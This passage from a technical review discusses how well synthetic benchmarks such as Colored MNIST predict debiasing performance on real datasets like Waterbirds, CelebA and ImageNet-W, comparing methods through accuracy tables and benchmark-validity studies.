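When most images are bias-neutral, a network meant to learn only the cue trains mostly on images without it. It learns the digits and gets a low loss on the neutral images. Learning from Failure then gives those images little weight when training the debiased network, although they are the best examples of the digits' shapes.

Kuang and colleagues showed this on versions of Colored MNIST with different biases. They also tested a remedy, Debias in Destruction (DiD), which shuffles patches of each image before passing it to the biased network. Shuffling breaks up the digit but keeps the colour. The table gives percentage accuracy on a balanced test set.

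| Method | No bias | Weak, rare bias | Strong, rare bias | Strong, common bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 53.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 70.2 | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Learning from Failure with DiD | 93.2 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| Feature swapping | 75.2 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Feature swapping with DiD | 92.2 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 70.5 |

Both methods helped only in the last column, which is the usual benchmark setting. Learning from Failure lowered the score by 24 points when there was no bias. Someone with a new dataset may not know which column applies to it.

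DiD mostly undid this damage. With DiD, neither method beat standard training on average accuracy in the first three columns, though with a strong, rare bias Learning from Failure scored 90.6% on conflicting images, compared with 85.2% for standard training. How well DiD works also depends on the kind of cue. Shuffling patches would scramble a cue defined by its position, such as Bassi and colleagues' white pixels, so the biased network could no longer learn it.

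Kuang and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't handle real-world biases, but their own results on real data are more mixed. They tested Just Train Twice on MultiNLI (pairs of sentences), CivilComments (online comments) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Just Train Twice with DiD | Group DRO, with bias labels |
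|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 50.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.2 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 | 91.5 |

Just Train Twice failed on MultiNLI but raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CivilComments and by 28 on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%. The prevalence figures cover only cues that people have already noticed and annotated, and COCO may contain many others.

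### Real datasets disagree with one another

Results also differ among photographic datasets, so poor agreement with them counts less heavily against coloured digits. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of 22 methods across datasets. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

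Bell and colleagues set three conditions for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To define "similar", they train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well the two explain the labels of the worst test group:

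$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{standard}})}$$

A high *K* means that the cue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. A valid benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar *K*.

Coloured digits did very well on the first two conditions. The accuracy of standard training varied more between groups than on any of the other ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 35.7 points against 12.7 for Waterbirds. The spread between methods was 22.5 points, the second largest after a set of chest X-rays. On the third condition, coloured digits were in the middle, with a score of 0.24. Waterbirds scored 0.41, and ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, scored 0.03.

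Bell and colleagues also tried choosing a method for a new dataset by taking the winner on the benchmark with the closest *K*. On most datasets, this beat using the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Coloured digits were the closest match only once, for MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. LISA, the winner on the digits, scored 72.3% on MetaShift, below the 80.0% from simply resampling the rare groups. The match was not very close, since *K* was 0.80 for the digits and 0.18 for MetaShift.

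LISA was the best method on both the digits and Waterbirds, whereas in Lee and colleagues' evaluation the best method differed between the two. The two studies used different methods, scores and versions of the digits. Neither is enough to establish whether results on digits generally predict results on Waterbirds.

### Datasets that can't reveal a shortcut

Tests on natural data may not penalise shortcuts at all. On many datasets meant to test how models cope with new conditions, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also do best under the new conditions, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) suggest that this can happen because the cue still predicts the label in the new conditions, so a model that uses it loses no accuracy. The pattern therefore need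 not mean that shortcuts do little harm. They derived conditions under which a change of data does reveal reliance on a cue, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

In Colored MNIST (Arjovsky), a model that reads only colour beats one that reads only the digit in training, but loses to it on the test set, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical support for tests like this, in which the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker.

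According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world datasets. In many of them they found accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also had higher accuracy on the shifted one. This complicates a common objection to synthetic tests. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization? (2026)* notes that large performance gaps remain on WILDS even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks, but a debiasing method can't close such a gap if shortcuts didn't cause it. New hospitals or cameras also change the images in ways unrelated to a false cue.

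Averages can also hide shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of related images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will turn up some reversals by chance, so the evidence is stronger where the selected images clearly have something in common.

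*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests getting a test with the right properties from natural data by looking for outside events, such as a pandemic, that changed a correlation. An experimenter who plants a cue can change the correlation by altering one number.

### The same mechanism in photographs

The order in which a network learns a planted cue and the intended feature may carry over to real datasets even where the rankings of methods don't. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, showed it landbirds on land in three forms: the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. Nam and colleagues had inferred the same order for coloured digits from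 the losses on aligned and conflicting images.

A higher bias rate can also hurt performance on unbiased photographs. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts (2025)* trained models to detect buses and trucks, with vehicle colour as the cue. When the bias rate rose from 0.75 to 0.9, performance on trucks improved by 4.2% on test data with the same bias but fell by 21% on the original, unbiased data. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiment on ten coloured digits, standard training lost only about 4 points between rates of 0.8 and 0.9. Telling a truck from a bus by its shape is harder than reading a digit, which may be why a weaker correlation did more harm. The experiments also differ in the number of classes and the measure of performance, so a bias rate that is mild for digits may not be mild for photographs.

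*A Whac a Mole Dilemma (2023)* planted a cue only at test time, to measure a shortcut that models had already learned from real photographs. Its test set, ImageNet-W, adds a transparent watermark to the ordinary ImageNet validation images. Models from ResNet-50 to large foundation models treated the watermark as a sign of the class "carton". Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50.

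That approach requires someone to suspect the watermark first. *Escaping the SpuriVerse (2025)* instead looks for false cues in existing multiple-choice benchmarks for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It uses GPT-4o in the early steps of the search, then checks the candidate cues with altered examples and human annotators. The cues it finds are natural, but the paper acknowledges that relying on GPT-4o may favour the kinds that occur in that model's training data. Planting a cue avoids this selection problem, but the experimenter has to choose the shortcut in advance.
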